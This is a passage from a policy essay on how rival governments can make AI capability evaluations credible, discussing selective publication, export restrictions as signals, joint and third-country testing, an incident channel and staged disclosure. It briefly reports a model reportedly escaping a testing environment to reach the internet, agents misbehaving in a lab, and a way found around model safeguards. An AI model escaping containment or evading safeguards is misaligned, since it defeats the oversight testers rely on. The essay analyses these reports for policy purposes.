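A may not want to correct B if B overestimates Larch. The overestimate may make B more careful about attacking A, and A's government may not want to embarrass one of its own companies. But B might also rush its own programme or try to steal Larch. These risks grow with B's fear, and A is unlikely to know precisely how frightened B is.

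B should also ask which results A chose not to publish. If A ran ten tests and released only the one that Larch failed, B could repeat that test honestly and still be misled. A could reduce this suspicion by promising, before it sees any results, to publish them all on the same schedule whatever they show. Revealing alarming results to B would be a real disadvantage for A, but B has little reason to trust the reassuring results unless A is willing to publish the alarming ones too.

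### When officials act

Officials' actions also reveal what they believe. In June the US government's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off foreign customers and cost an American company sales. A foreign analyst could reasonably think that Washington wouldn't have done this if the claims about the models were mostly marketing. Such an action is more persuasive than a statement, by Fearon's argument, because a government that didn't believe in the danger would be less willing to accept the lost sales.

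Suppose A would restrict Larch half the time if the claim about it were true, and one time in five if it were false. When B sees a restriction, its estimate of the probability that the claim is true rises from 60% to 79%. If A then denies that Larch has the ability, B's estimate falls only to 71%. So a government that restricts a model as a precaution and later finds it harmless may have trouble convincing anyone that it is.

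But the restriction shows what officials feared, which may not be what the developer claimed. The June directive reportedly followed the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards, so it is better evidence that officials doubted those safeguards than that the models had a new ability. Politics may also play a part. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took charge of CAISI, and some officials told The Wall Street Journal that they felt the request stemmed from the administration's feud with the company. An analyst abroad might suspect a similar motive for the directive.

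Officials may also have acted because the developer's briefing alarmed them. If so, an analyst who treats the restriction as independent confirmation counts the developer's claim twice.

The end of a restriction is ambiguous too. Leicht writes that the administration accepted Fable 5's release after Anthropic had explained and demonstrated its classifiers in long negotiations. If so, officials were satisfied with the classifiers, but a rival who saw only that the controls had ended could easily and mistakenly conclude that officials had judged the model weak.

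Withholding a report can also reveal something. If CAISI published a report on every American model except one, readers would wonder why. A complete halt reveals less about any particular model, as does British ministers' refusal to name the models under test. A partial halt is harder to defend to foreign readers. If CAISI reports on Chinese models that trail American ones but not on new American models, a Chinese reader may conclude that Washington publishes only results that make the United States look good. That conclusion may be unfair, since secrecy about American models has other explanations, but the published record doesn't rule it out.

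### Making a result believable

The surest way to convince a rival of a result is to use a test the rival can run on a model it can get. CAISI's work on Chinese open-weight models comes close to this. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Carnegie Mellon University has made ExploitBench public. A laboratory in Beijing that doubted CAISI's figure could check it without contacting anyone in the United States.

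The laboratory shouldn't expect to get the same number. CAISI's report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint report by UK AISI and CAISI, published later in July, scored it at 24%. The settings or the number of runs may have differed. A gap of under three points doesn't change the conclusion, but both sides would need to agree in advance how large a gap counts as a contradiction.

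Unfortunately, this method works best for models that Chinese analysts can already test for themselves, such as GLM-5.2. They are uncertain about closed American models, which, unlike CAISI, they can't test without filters. The United States can therefore prove much more to China about Chinese models than about its own.

Joint testing makes it harder for one government to misrepresent the results, because its partner could object. But Beijing might trust a joint American and British report little more than an American one, particularly as Britain's AISI depends on American companies for access to their models. A joint test with Chinese scientists would be more persuasive in China. The United States and China could begin with an open-weight model, choose the tasks together, run them separately and compare the scores. Neither would have to reveal a secret model, and each would learn how the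 other tests. This would not settle any claim about a closed model, but China would understand the method behind any American results it later received for one.

A third country's institute might be trusted by both sides. It would need enough skill to run the test, permission to use the model, and independence from the country whose model it was testing. Skill is the easiest requirement to meet, because an institute in Singapore, say, could follow the shared practices listed in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and testers elsewhere would understand its results.

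Getting permission is harder, because Washington reportedly asked developers to make even the British wait and is unlikely to welcome early tests in a country that is also close to China. The United States is less likely to give access to a more neutral institute, even though that neutrality would make the institute's report more persuasive to Beijing. The neutral institute's staff could instead work in the developer's offices, on the developer's computers, and take away only the results, but China would then have to believe that the developer had given them the real model.

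A rival also has more reason to believe an institute that publishes embarrassing information about itself. After agents misbehaved in its laboratory, AISI disclosed the incident, then published an update on its security and an explanation of what had gone wrong.

The United States also announced direct talks with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The announcement included a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

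Fearon's argument suggests that talking alone won't achieve much, because each side can mislead the other as easily in private as in public. But in private talks, American officials could show evidence that they wouldn't publish, and Chinese specialists could ask questions about it, which they can't do with a public statement.

The incident channel may do more for trust than general talks about capability. Suppose that an American model attacks a Chinese server during a test and the United States reports the time and the address. Chinese engineers can check the report against their own logs. The United States also has little reason to invent an incident that makes its own industry look careless. Incidents involving Chinese models could be checked too. Khanna cites reports that Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. Its developer, Moonshot, could try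 to reproduce the escape if American testers described their setup. After a few such reports had proved accurate, each government would have some basis for judging statements by the other that it couldn't check.

### The case for keeping results secret

Publication can help attackers. If a report shows that one model is much better than the others at breaking into browsers, criminals learn which one to buy or steal. A report that explains how testers got past a filter is more dangerous until the developer fixes the filter. In July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. That could attract criminals to the model, but they would soon have found out for themselves, and the warning gave defenders a little time, so publication was probably right. Publication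 would be harder to justify for a closed model with an unrepaired flaw.

Publishing the tasks can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them. A rival that studied the tasks could learn which attacks a government worries about and which it has overlooked. Japan faced a similar problem in 1904, when proving its strength would have meant revealing its plan.

Publishing a confirmed result can also cause trouble. If a government proves publicly that a model can break into defended networks, it may set off the rush it hoped to prevent by correcting exaggerations. Foreign spies would also learn that the model is worth stealing. So a government that cares only about keeping rivals calm might reasonably prefer to say nothing about any model.

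These are good reasons for withholding some details, but secrecy also hides mistakes and poor decisions. Leicht argues that classification reinforces itself, because once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can claim that only they understand the subject, and nobody outside can show otherwise. He still expects governments to tighten their control, because the security risks are real and politicians will want to be seen to act. He would therefore keep civilian agencies and outside evaluators involved, so some expertise stays where the public and Congress can use it.

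AP compares AI testing with car safety, where the US government crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards from it. The comparison shows what the public is missing, but unlike crash data, some AI results would help an attacker. A better rule would be to decide whether to publish each part of a report by how much harm it could do. Testers can usually publish the score, the budget, the number of attempts and the model version without much risk. They have more reason to withhold the tasks and the successful attack methods.

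Governments could also publish in stages. On the day of a test, an institute could release a cryptographic hash of its tasks and results, as Anthropic did with its undisclosed vulnerabilities. It would publish the documents once the flaws were repaired and the tasks had become too easy to be worth protecting. AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which the best models now almost always solve, might be suitable for early release. A rival could use the hash to confirm that the institute hadn't changed its findings, but it would still need the right version of the model to repeat the test. By the time it could check the result, its analysts might be more worried about a newer model.
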